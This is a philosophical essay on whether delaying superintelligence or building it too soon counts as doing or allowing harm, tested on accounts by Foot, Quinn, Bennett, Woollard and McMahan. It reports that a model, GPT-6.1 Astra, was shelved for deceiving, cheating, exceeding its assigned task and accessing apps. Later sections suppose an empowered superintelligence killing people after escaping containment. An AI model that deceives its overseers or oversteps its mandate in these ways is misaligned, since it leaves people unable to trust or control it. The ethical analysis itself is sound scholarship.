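# Doing and allowing harm in the timing of superintelligence: responsibility for delay and for acting too soon

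## What is the dispute, and what do doing and allowing mean?

A person does harm when they are its source, for example by pushing a swimmer under water. A person allows harm when they do not prevent harm they could have prevented, for example by not rescuing someone who is drowning. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether this difference matters morally. The question now bears on the timing of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field. People die every day of diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure, but a badly behaved one might kill everyone. Whoever has power over the timing therefore risks deaths both by delaying and by going ahead.

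One option is to withhold superintelligence, which means either declining to build, release or empower it or stopping others from doing so. Empowering an AI system means giving it the authority or access to act on a large scale without human approval of each step.

### The two accusations

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that deaths that an AI "prevented from existing" could have averted are "a form of murder". He meant AI in general, and his examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. His wording applies more clearly to people who stop AI from being built than to an engineer who merely declines to work on it.

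Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) implicitly make the opposite accusation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such systems under control, and both think governments can still prevent this outcome. They do not use the word murder, but if they are right, whoever builds superintelligence will bring about the death of everyone alive.

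The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reversed their title: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Bostrom observes that most people who have ever lived are already dead, and that the rest of us will die within a few decades. Others had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is unharmed, whereas a patient who refuses the operation still has the disease.

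Bostrom's paper treats continuing deaths as a harm of waiting, to be weighed against the safety that waiting might bring, but it accuses nobody of murder. Bostrom also warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The two camps are closer than the slogans suggest. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, yet seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In Bostrom's own models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready, and people would die during that pause too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström found the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances, but agreed that an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues the goals people intend for it) would offer excellent prospects of much longer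 life. The two camps disagree mostly about how large the risk is and who may impose it on whom.

### How many deaths are at stake

Bostrom puts daily deaths at 170,000, or about 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or a little over 172,000 a day, and expect the number to rise for decades as the world's population ages. Acting too soon could endanger the whole living population, about 8.2 billion people.

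The daily figure of 170,000 counts deaths from every cause. AI could prevent only some of them, nobody knows how many, and only if it worked as hoped. If, for illustration, a superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and had an even chance of behaving well, the expected loss of life from a year's delay would be a quarter of the year's 62 million deaths, or about 15 million. That is still a very large number, but a campaigner who multiplies 170,000 by the length of a proposed pause assumes that the cures would reach everybody and that nothing would go wrong.

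Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass through clinical trials and then spread around the world. If superintelligence faced even part of the same lag, most people who die this year would die whatever anyone decided today. The additional deaths from a year's delay would come years from now, in the extra year before the cures arrive. The number of deaths might be much the same, but nobody could identify the victims in advance. "Deaths during a delay" is shorthand for these later deaths.

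### Doing, allowing and enabling

Both slogans have the form "if this, then everyone dies", and a sentence of that form cannot show whether anyone does harm or allows it. A swimmer drowns if you hold their head under water, and a struggling swimmer drowns if you keep the life preserver in your hands. In both cases the swimmer would have lived had you acted differently. But you are the source of the drowning only in the first case, because in the second the water was already killing the swimmer when you failed to throw the preserver.

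Someone who allows a harm is still involved in it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose work is discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, thought it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as similar to "I had nothing to do with it". People who favor delay cannot excuse themselves just by pointing out that disease causes the deaths.

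Some cases are hard to classify as either doing or allowing harm. One is enabling harm, which means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm already under way, such as a rock in the path of a runaway cart. Philippa Foot, one of the founders of the modern debate, classed enabling as a way of allowing harm.

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Consequentialists, who think that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are, reject it. Almost all of their opponents accept it, including deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences.

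The words "other things equal" are an important part of the doctrine. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could turn it onto a side track where five others stand. Although the numbers are the same, the bystander must not turn it, which suggests that killing five is harder to justify than letting five die. Many people think the bystander may turn the trolley if only one person is on the side track. The doctrine is compatible with that verdict, since a strong enough reason can justify doing harm. It is also compatible with the views that killing in self-defense can be acceptable and that letting one's own children starve is appalling.

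### Three distinctions that resemble it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to differ from the distinction between acting and omitting to act, though philosophers disagree about the cases. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and so does something to the play by staying at home. In Bennett's example, a donor telephones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment, and a child whom the money would have fed starves. The donor acted, but arguably only allowed the death. Signing a ban on AI training is an act and leaving a dangerous system running is an omission, but neither side can prove its case just by showing who acted and who didn't.

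The distinction between intended and foreseen harm is also separate from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid hitting several kills that person without wanting the death. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune wants the death but merely allows it. Hardly anyone on either side of the argument over superintelligence wants people to die. A developer who accepts some risk of catastrophe isn't trying to cause one, nor does a campaigner for a pause want people to die of cancer. If one of them is more to blame than the other, intention is unlikely to be the reason.

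The probability of a harm also doesn't settle whether someone does it or allows it. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed the victim, even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. Someone who neglects a houseplant that nobody else can water guarantees its death but only allows it. An AI catastrophe is possible, while people die from ordinary causes every day, so someone who ranked harms by certainty alone might worry more about delay. That ranking wouldn't show which harms people do and which they allow. The person would also have to account for doubt about whether AI could have prevented the ordinary deaths.

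### Causing, justifying and deserving blame

Someone who calls a death murder claims that the accused killed the victim, had no adequate justification, and deserves severe blame. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. A surgeon whose careful operation kills a consenting patient may have caused the death, yet have acted permissibly and deserve no blame.

The word "cause" is ambiguous. On a common account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By that test, failing to water a plant causes it to die, and keeping hold of the life preserver causes the swimmer to drown. Delay would likewise cause every death that an earlier superintelligence would have prevented. In a narrower sense, only people who do harm cause it, although philosophers have not managed to define that sense exactly. A claim that delay causes deaths can therefore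 be true in the wide sense without settling the dispute.

Permissibility concerns whether someone may do an act, given the reasons for and against it. Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for what they did or failed to do. James Rachels devised two cases in 1975 that illustrate the difference, though he had another purpose. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people struggle to see Jones as any better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

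Warren Quinn replied that this misreads the doctrine, which concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the cases cannot show whether one of them would have needed a stronger justification than the other. Quinn drew a comparison with privacy, where the police need less to justify entering your home without permission than an ordinary citizen does. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Quinn held that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. If that is correct, a government that delayed superintelligence to protect a favored industry, with no concern for the sick, might deserve more blame than a developer who empowered a system in good faith after careful testing, even if the system then did terrible damage.

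### The asymmetry claim

Those who see delay as the more innocent choice argue that withholding superintelligence allows the deaths that follow from waiting, while empowering a superintelligence that goes on to kill people is doing harm. On this view, an AI catastrophe is harder to justify than a delay that leads to the same number of deaths, and the people responsible for the catastrophe are more to blame.

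Not everyone who opposes building superintelligence needs this claim. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyone would die, counting lives is reason enough to wait. The asymmetry matters more when the risk is moderate and the expected deaths on the two sides are closer together, because a difference in kind could then tip the balance. The argument for it has five separate premises:

1. Withholding superintelligence only allows deaths. This is most plausible of a company that declines to build. A government that forbids willing companies to build looks more like someone holding back a rescuer.
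2. A catastrophe would be something that the people who empowered the AI did. The system's own conduct would stand between their decision and the deaths, so one could argue that they only failed to stop it.
3. The doctrine of doing and allowing is true. Consequentialists deny this, and a defense of the doctrine that works for drownings may not extend to decisions about technology.
4. Other things are near enough to equal. In fact one side of the choice involves a risk of catastrophe and the other a steady toll, and many of the people at risk from superintelligence are also people it might save, as in Bostrom's surgery. Governments may also have duties to protect their citizens that bystanders lack.
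5. Whatever is harder to justify is also more blameworthy. Quinn's reply to Rachels gives a reason to doubt it.

If one of the premises is false, the implications depend on which one. If a government that bans superintelligence does harm, and so do developers who cause a catastrophe, the doctrine no longer favors either of them. The same is true if both only allow harm. The ban might even do harm while the developers merely allow what their system does, in which case the doctrine would count against the ban. If only the premise linking justification to blame is false, a catastrophe could remain harder to justify without its makers deserving more blame than those who delayed. Even if all five premises are true, the doctrine does not automatically favor delay, because it compares equal harms, and a large enough number of preventable deaths could justify taking some risk of doing harm.

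## Does withholding superintelligence merely allow the deaths that follow?

A company can withhold superintelligence by keeping its own system off the market, and a government or court can do so by stopping others from building one. Philosophers have drawn the line between doing and allowing harm in several ways, which lead to the same conclusion about the company but different conclusions about people who stop others.

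### Three cases from 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. OpenAI gave up a model that should have been much better than its predecessor at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI made and owned the model it withheld.

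Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of withholding in November. He wants legislation that would let the government block the release of the most advanced models, and also their training and use inside a company, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits people would lose. But under such a law, officials could still stop a company that wanted to go ahead.

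The third case is a lawsuit that four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed in San Francisco on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The complaint includes the development of superintelligence among the practices it calls unlawful (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). No court had ruled on it when Bot Mutiny, a news site, published its report. The plaintiffs cannot halt anything themselves. If they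 won, the court would stop the companies, which would put it in much the same position as a government that blocks a lab.

None of these cases involved a superintelligence, and nobody has shown that any of them led to a death. To apply the philosophical accounts, we can suppose that the system in each case would have led to cures for fatal diseases, and that people died because it came later or not at all.

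### Foot on harmful sequences

Philippa Foot thought that every harm results from a sequence of events, and that whether a person does or allows the harm depends on how they are related to that sequence. Suppose a boulder rolls down a hill and crushes someone. You could initiate the sequence by pushing the boulder, or sustain it by pushing the boulder again when it was about to stop. You could enable the sequence by clearing away a rock that would have stopped the boulder, or forbear to prevent it by not putting a rock in the way when you could have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

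When someone dies of cancer, the harmful sequence runs from the first abnormal cells to the failure of an organ. A company that shelves its model neither starts that sequence nor keeps it going, so it forbears to prevent the death. A government that blocks a lab doesn't start the sequence or keep it going either. Of Foot's four relations, enabling fits the government best, although the government stops a barrier from being put up rather than removing one. On this reading, the government also merely allows the death.

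Most of the people who would die because of a delay are not ill yet, so it may seem odd to say that the government is letting a harmful sequence continue. Warren Quinn raised a similar problem with a man who regularly refuels an elderly neighbor's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbor freezes to death. The man allows the death, yet the neighbor hardly seemed to be in danger before he left. In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard replied that the order of events is irrelevant. If you drive past a trapped man whom a boulder will crush, you allow his death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll hours later. The test is whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of what you do. A government that delays superintelligence today can therefore allow the death of someone who will develop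 cancer in 2040.

Woollard conceded that Foot never explained what "appropriately independent" means. The phrase cannot mean that the harm would have happened whatever the person did, because people who allow harm could usually have prevented it. Woollard considered Foot's account the most promising but thought it needed more work.

### Quinn on actions and inactions

Quinn instead held that you do harm if your most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm if it is an inaction. He needed the word "direct" because people who fail to help are usually doing something else. In an example from Woollard's survey, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to the hospital and passes Charlie, who is trapped in the path of a boulder. Driving is an action, but it contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why the worker did not free him. The worker's most direct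 contribution is the failure to free Charlie, so the worker allows his death. If the boulder were blocking the road and the worker pushed it toward Charlie to get through, the push would be the most direct contribution and the worker would kill him.

OpenAI's employees tested the model, discussed the results and issued a statement. These actions matter to a patient only because they explain why nobody released the model, so on Quinn's account OpenAI allows the patient's death. A government that orders a lab to stop training contributes most directly by giving the order, which is an action, so it does harm. The same is true of plaintiffs whose lawsuit succeeds.

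Quinn allowed that people can sometimes kill without acting. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits a person on the track, but lets it continue in order to reach the destination. Quinn thought that the passenger kills that person, because the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose. This exception does not apply to OpenAI, because diseases do not serve its purposes. A pension fund that withheld a cure it owned in order to pay fewer pensions would be closer to Quinn's passenger.

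Jonathan Bennett objected that Quinn's account assumes we already know which ways of behaving count as actions. Suppose OpenAI had set a timer to publish GPT-6.1 Astra automatically and then switched it off. Switching it off is an action, so Quinn's account implies that OpenAI does harm, whereas a company that never set a timer merely allows it. It is hard to believe that the difference between doing and allowing harm depends on the publishing software. Quinn suspected that some cases of withdrawing help would need special treatment, but he never explained what that treatment would be.

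### What would have happened otherwise

In the simplest version of another approach, you do harm if the harm would not have occurred had you never existed. You therefore do harm if you push a swimmer's head under water, but merely allow it if you fail to rescue a swimmer who would have drowned even if you had never existed. By this test, OpenAI allows deaths when it shelves a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody would have had the model without OpenAI. A regulator that blocks a lab does harm, because the lab would have gone ahead without the regulator.

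Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, showed how easily such tests go wrong. In his example, a king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs food from his elder brother, now king, who refuses and lets him starve. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the new king killed him, although he plainly only allowed the death. With governments, the test can fail in the opposite direction. If the United States government had never existed, there might have been no American AI labs to block, and patients would have been no better off. The government would then not count as doing harm, but for a reason unrelated to its order.

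Alan Donagan's version avoids this problem by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had been unable to act at that moment, for example because they were asleep. If the officials had all been asleep, the lab would have trained its model, so the block still counts as doing harm. But Frances Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample to this version too. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died even if Sassan had fallen asleep, so Donagan's version implies that Sassan merely allowed the death, when he obviously killed Victor.

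The case of the second assassin bears on the lawsuit because others are also asking courts to restrain AI companies. Claims Journal reported that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. If Florida would have won a complete halt anyway, the nonprofits might argue that their suit made no difference to any patient, but Sassan could make the same argument about his bullet, since another assassin would have killed his victim anyway.

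Kagan considered one more refinement, under which a person does harm if the harm would not have occurred had they reacted differently. This removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because people who allow a harm could also have prevented it by reacting differently.

Woollard traced the trouble to an assumption that a person who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. She proposed applying the test to the person's conduct instead of to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not have been true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it was an action. If OpenAI had never existed, it would still have been true that OpenAI did not release a model, so not releasing it was an inaction. A court order would not have existed without the court, so issuing one is an action. The test provides some of the explanation Quinn lacked, but Woollard doubted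 that the distinction between action and inaction matches the one between doing and allowing.

### Bennett on the number of alternatives

Bennett distinguished cases by counting the alternatives open to you. On his view, you are "positively relevant" to a harm, which is roughly what others mean by doing it, if most of the ways you could have behaved at the time would not have led to it. If you pour salt on a slug and it dies, you are positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else you might have done would have spared it. You are not positively relevant if a car crushes the slug because you did not move it off the road, since it would still have been there if you had done almost anything else.

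Publishing a model takes specific steps, and most of what OpenAI's employees could have done in October would have left the model unpublished, so OpenAI allows the deaths. Blocking a lab also takes specific steps, and most of what officials could have done that day would have left the lab free to continue, so the officials do harm.

Quinn attacked this account with two cases. In the first, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Most movements would save Bill, so Bennett has to say that Henry does harm by keeping still. In the second, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. Most of the ways he could behave would kill Bill, so Bennett has to say that Henry merely allows the death if he waves an arm. Most people judge both cases the other way round. Bennett answered that one can sometimes do harm by keeping still.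 If you found yourself sitting on someone's chest, and any movement would let them breathe, it seems natural to say that you would suffocate them by staying put.

The cases about Henry are contrived, but laws can create situations with the same structure. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could train a model unless the government intervened. A stricter law might forbid such training until an official signed a license. On Bennett's account, an official who didn't sign the license would merely allow the resulting deaths, because most of the other things the official could have done would also have left it unsigned. An official who issued a stop order under the milder law would do harm. Yet both officials would prevent the same lab from training its model, perhaps for the same reason. One could reply that under the stricter law the legislature did the harm when it passed the ban. In that case,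 the choice of default would only determine whether the legislature or the official was responsible for doing the harm.

Bennett thought the line between doing and allowing harm has no moral significance in itself. In his view, it can hardly matter whether many or few of your alternatives would have led to the same death. He suggested that killing usually seems worse because it is usually easy to avoid, while saving people often takes effort. When killing and letting die are equally hard to avoid, he thought, they are morally equal. Releasing a finished model and leaving a lab alone both take little effort. The drawback of either is the danger from the AI system, which might be the same in both cases. If Bennett was right, the fact that a company only allows deaths does not make its conduct morally better than a government's. Some philosophers disagree, including Woollard, who has defended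 the moral relevance of Bennett's own distinction (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard later developed Foot's idea in a book, which Blair (2015) reviewed in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. She called a fact substantial if it can be part of a harmful sequence, rather than merely a condition for it. Facts about what is the case are substantial, while facts about what is not the case are normally insubstantial unless they are contrary to what people normally take for granted. On her account, you do harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects your behavior to the harm.

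If you push a car down a slope and it rolls over a cliff, for example, the push and the rolling are both substantial facts, and you kill the driver. If the car is already rolling and you fail to put a rock in its path, your failure and the absence of the rock are both insubstantial, and you allow the death. If you take away a rock that would have stopped the car, moving the rock is a substantial fact, but it leads to the death only through the absence of a rock, which is insubstantial. This breaks the chain of substantial facts, so you again allow the death.

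But taking the rock away is doing harm if the rock belongs to the driver. Woollard called the absence of a barrier "relatively substantial" in two situations. The barrier may belong to the victim, or to someone else who has legitimately authorized its use to protect the victim. Or the victim may have a claim to the barrier based on something other than need.

OpenAI had planned to launch its model in October, so people were surprised when it did not. Woollard classed Foot's absent actor as doing harm to the audience because people take it for granted that actors will appear. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might have done harm to customers who had planned around the launch. But nobody is surprised that there is no cure for cancer, so that absence breaks the chain from OpenAI to a cancer patient's death, and OpenAI merely allows the death. A government's stop order is a substantial fact, but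 it too leads to deaths through the absence of a cure, so whether the government does harm depends on ownership. The government would do harm if it blocked a working system that a lab owned and had committed to treating patients. It would only allow harm if the lab had made no such commitment and the patients had no other claim to the system.

Jacob Blair doubted that expectations should matter this much. In one case, a woman who is tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief crashes and dies. Woollard can say that the woman did harm because people expect cars to have brakes. But if everyone in the neighborhood removed their brake cables, a missing cable would no longer be surprising, and the woman would merely allow the death. Blair found that implausible. Delaying AI raises the same problem in reverse. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that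 AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If the public came to count on those cures, a delay that now counts as allowing harm might then count as doing it, although nobody had behaved differently.

Blair also questioned the idea that an absence breaks the causal chain. A stab to the heart kills through an absence, because it stops blood from reaching the brain, yet nobody thinks the attacker merely allows the death. Someone could reply that people take blood flow for granted, but then the distinction between doing and allowing would again depend on expectations.

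### Removing a barrier

The accounts disagree about governments and plaintiffs mainly because they treat the removal of barriers differently. Removing a barrier cannot always count as merely allowing harm. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns the trigger fires the bullet by releasing a part that holds the mechanism back, yet shooting someone is a standard example of killing rather than letting die.

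Jeff McMahan argued that removing a protection against harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. In one of his cases, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net below. McMahan thought that an enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, but that the firefighter merely allows the jumper's death if the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two other people. He also thought that you merely allow deaths in a variant of Bennett's canceled donation, in which you telephone your accountant to stop a mistaken payment of 10% of your income that would have saved lives in a poor village.

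McMahan used three tests to separate the cases:

1. Did the person who removed the aid also provide it?
2. Does the aid sustain itself, or does it need more from the provider?
3. Is the aid already operating?

Removing aid counts as allowing harm only if you provided the aid and it either needs more from you or is not yet operating. Otherwise, removing it counts as doing harm.

OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra and had not yet put it into service, so shelving it is like stopping the payment to the village. Even the timer case is clear under McMahan's tests, because it makes no difference whether a provider cancels its own help by acting or by doing nothing. Under the same tests, switching off a system that was already saving patients would be allowing harm if it ran on the company's servers, because it would need constant electricity and maintenance from the company. If hospitals had downloaded the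 system and ran it themselves, the company would do harm by disabling their copies.

A government that blocks a lab did not provide the aid, so it fails McMahan's first test and does harm. The same is true of plaintiffs who win a halt. McMahan allowed one exception, for a person who acts on another's behalf. It makes no difference which firefighter moves the net if the second is acting for the first. This exception might apply to a government that restrains a company at the company's request. Amodei has asked for a law that would bind Anthropic along with its competitors, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, as Stanton reported. An order against Anthropic might therefore count as Anthropic's own decision carried out by someone else, but an order against a competitor that objected would not.

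Samuel Rickless rejected this approach and held that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm. He thought the malice of the enemy who moves the net distorts our judgment. If a passerby with no grudge moved the net to save five people, Rickless would say the passerby merely allowed the jumper to die. He argued that someone who pulls the lever of a gallows does kill, but only because nothing threatened the victim until the lever moved. If Rickless is right, a government that blocks a lab to protect the public merely allows patients to die, as the passerby does, because disease already threatened them.

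Woollard answered with two cases in which a man acts out of love. He needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in a nearby building. If he takes his own net from under the jumper, he seems only to refuse to let the jumper use it. If he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, he seems to do harm. Malice therefore cannot explain the whole difference. But the cases also suggest that who owns the net matters more than who set it up, and patients do not own the labs' models.

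Other philosophers concluded that removing a barrier to harm is neither doing nor allowing harm. Matthew Hanser called it preventing people from being saved. He thought it morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person who interferes. A government that keeps a lab's system from patients interferes with the lab's resources, so on Hanser's view it needs a better justification than a company that withholds its own system.

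Timothy Hall argued that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. He added that, unlike the rules about ordinary killing, the rules about denying resources do not rest on the personal rights people have before any political system exists. Whether a denial is wrong therefore depends much more on property law and regulation, and a government could argue that no company has a right to run a dangerous system.

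Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland described removing a barrier as enabling harm, which they ranked between doing harm and allowing it. On their view, you must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. A government that blocks a lab does something relevant to the deaths, but no complete causal process runs from its order to the patients. It would therefore enable the deaths, which the doctrine would place between allowing harm, as a company does when it shelves a model, and doing harm, as a company does when it poisons its customers.

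The table gives each account's verdict, assuming the withheld system would have saved people. "Does" and "allows" refer to the deaths that follow.

| Account | A company shelves its own system | A government blocks a willing lab | Plaintiffs win an order against a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, as usually read | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Quinn | Allows | Does | Does |
| Donagan | Allows | Does | Does, unless others would have won the same order |
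| Bennett | Allows | Does | Does, unless others would have won the same order |
| Woollard | Allows | Depends on who owns the system and who has a claim to it | As for the government |
| McMahan | Allows | Does | Does |
| Rickless | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Hanser | Allows | Prevents a rescue, which is worse than allowing | As for the government |
| Hall | Allows | Denies a resource, and rights decide how bad that is | As for the government |
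| Barry and Øverland | Allows | Enables, which lies between | Enables |

The verdicts on governments and plaintiffs are nearly the same because on none of these accounts does it matter whether someone stops a lab directly or persuades a judge to do it, though the judge's independent decision might still reduce the plaintiffs' responsibility. Only Foot and Rickless clearly allow a government to say that it merely lets people die, and both then have to explain why the enemy who takes away the net seems to be a killer. Woollard thought Foot could explain this by treating the removal of a victim's own barrier as a way of sustaining the harmful sequence. That would leave the government's position open, because the answer would again depend on who owns the barrier.

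### Can anyone block a rescue that does not exist yet?

Defenders of a government that stops a training run could say that it removes no barrier against death. The firefighter's net was already in place when the enemy took it, whereas the government prevents a system that does not exist from finding cures that nobody has discovered.

Small changes to McMahan's case make this defense look weak. Suppose the enemy locks the fire engine so that the firefighter cannot take the net out. The net never operates, but the enemy still seems to kill the jumper. Now suppose there is no net, but the firefighter has rope and enough time to make one. If the enemy steals the rope, the fact that the net did not exist is hardly a defense. In her survey, Woollard mentioned preventing the creation of a barrier alongside removing one, as a more roundabout way of preventing someone's rescue.

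Frances Kamm's description of letting die supports the same conclusion. She held that a person you let die loses only the life they would have had with your help. OpenAI's case fits this description because the model was its own to offer. A government stopping a lab does not fit, because the patients who die as a result lose the life they would have had with the lab's help, whether or not the lab had finished its work.

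But a training run is much further from a cure than a rope is from a net. The lab would have to succeed and someone would have to use the system for medicine, and even then the treatments would face the delays that Bostrom described. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. He blamed nobody for the timing. Suppose, though, that a ministry had closed the laboratory developing that cure for several years while the treatment was in trials. Families of patients who died in those years could reasonably say that the ministry blocked a rescue, even though no cure had yet been approved. If the ministry had instead closed a university department where one of the discoverers would later have studied, the same complaint would sound far-fetched, although just as many patients might have died as a result.

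Accounts based on ownership are more favorable to the government. Nobody can own an undiscovered cure or authorize its use, and it is hard to see how a patient could have a claim to it based on more than need. Someone who joined a clinical trial in return for a promise of later treatment might have such a claim, but most patients would not. Woollard's account therefore implies that a government that stopped an early training run would probably only allow the deaths. On McMahan's account, the fact that aid is not yet operating excuses only the person who was providing it, so the government could still be doing harm if the lab was already on the way to saving people.

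The stage at which a government steps in therefore matters. A government that stopped the release of a finished system, after tests had shown that it could find effective treatments, would be blocking a rescue in a fairly ordinary sense. A government that stopped a training run years earlier, when nobody knew what the system would be able to do, could more plausibly claim that it had merely allowed the deaths. Amodei's proposal would let officials step in at either stage.

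## Would a catastrophe caused by an empowered AI be something its makers did?

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence and lets it run laboratories and factories so that it can cure diseases, but it kills a great many people. Those who see delay as the more innocent choice assume that the company killed those people, much as you would kill a hiker by pushing a boulder down a hill. Unlike a boulder, though, the superintelligence made plans and carried them out, and nobody at the company chose or wanted the deaths. If the company merely failed to stop something else from killing people, its position is closer to that of a government whose delay lets people die of cancer.

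The philosophical accounts suggest four descriptions of what the company did. It may have started the harmful sequence, removed a barrier that was holding back a harm, or acted through the system, as a driver acts through a car. The fourth possibility is that the system is itself an agent, whose decision to kill comes between the company and the deaths.

### Starting the harmful sequence

Diseases threaten people whatever AI companies do, but a dangerous superintelligence threatens nobody until someone builds it. Its makers are therefore naturally described, in Foot's terms, as initiating the harm. They train the system and give it access to factories, it acts, and people die. Each step is something that happened rather than something that failed to happen, so on Woollard's account an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects the makers to the victims.

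A catastrophe caused by an AI is something its makers did only if the AI's conduct follows from how they built and used it. They need not have been able to predict that conduct. If you push a boulder down a wooded hill, its path follows from the push and the slope. You may not know which way it will bounce, but you still crush whoever it hits.

The makers also need not have foreseen any deaths to count as having killed people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a motorist who drives into someone without realizing it has undoubtedly killed that person. Likewise, if a company tested its system carefully and had good reason to think it safe, but the system went on to kill people, the company would still have killed them rather than let them die. Its ignorance could reduce the blame it deserves.

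Ordinary killings often involve omissions. A driver who runs someone over may have failed to brake, to look or to get the car serviced, and those failures matter only because the driver set the car moving. So even if the company's real fault was failing to give the system enough concern for human life, as an engineer might argue, the catastrophe could still be something the company did.

### Removing a barrier

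The makers would have enabled the harm, rather than done it, only if the danger already existed and something was holding it back. This better describes people who release a system that others made. Suppose a lab trains a dangerous superintelligence and keeps it on isolated computers, and a customer later connects it to the internet. If the system was already going to attack people as soon as it could, the customer removed a barrier. Foot would say that the customer allowed the deaths, while Barry and Øverland would place the customer's conduct between doing and allowing. If the system became dangerous only because of the task the customer gave it, there was no earlier threat to release, and the customer started the harm. What the customer foresaw would not determine which description is correct, but a customer who had read the lab's warnings would be much more to blame than one who had received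 none.

The lab can hardly use this defense, because it created the threat that the barrier contained. Similarly, someone who raises a tiger and then opens its cage in a crowded street can't excuse themselves by saying that the tiger was already dangerous.

By McMahan's tests, a lab that switched off its AI's containment would merely allow the resulting deaths, because the lab provides the containment and has to keep it working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar problem with the gallows. If the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever, McMahan's account may imply that this person merely allows the hanging. Both results look like reasons to doubt the tests. Rickless calls the person who pulls the lever a killer because nothing threatened the victim beforehand, and that reason also applies to a lab whose own work created the threat.

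### Acting through the system

In the full version of Quinn's train case, the passenger who declines to stop is on the way to rescue five people. Pulling the cord would spare the person on the track, but freeing that person would take so long that the five would die. Quinn counted letting the train continue as killing because the passenger controls the train and wants it to keep going. A passenger who left the cord alone for some other reason, and would not have minded if someone else had pulled it, would merely let the person die.

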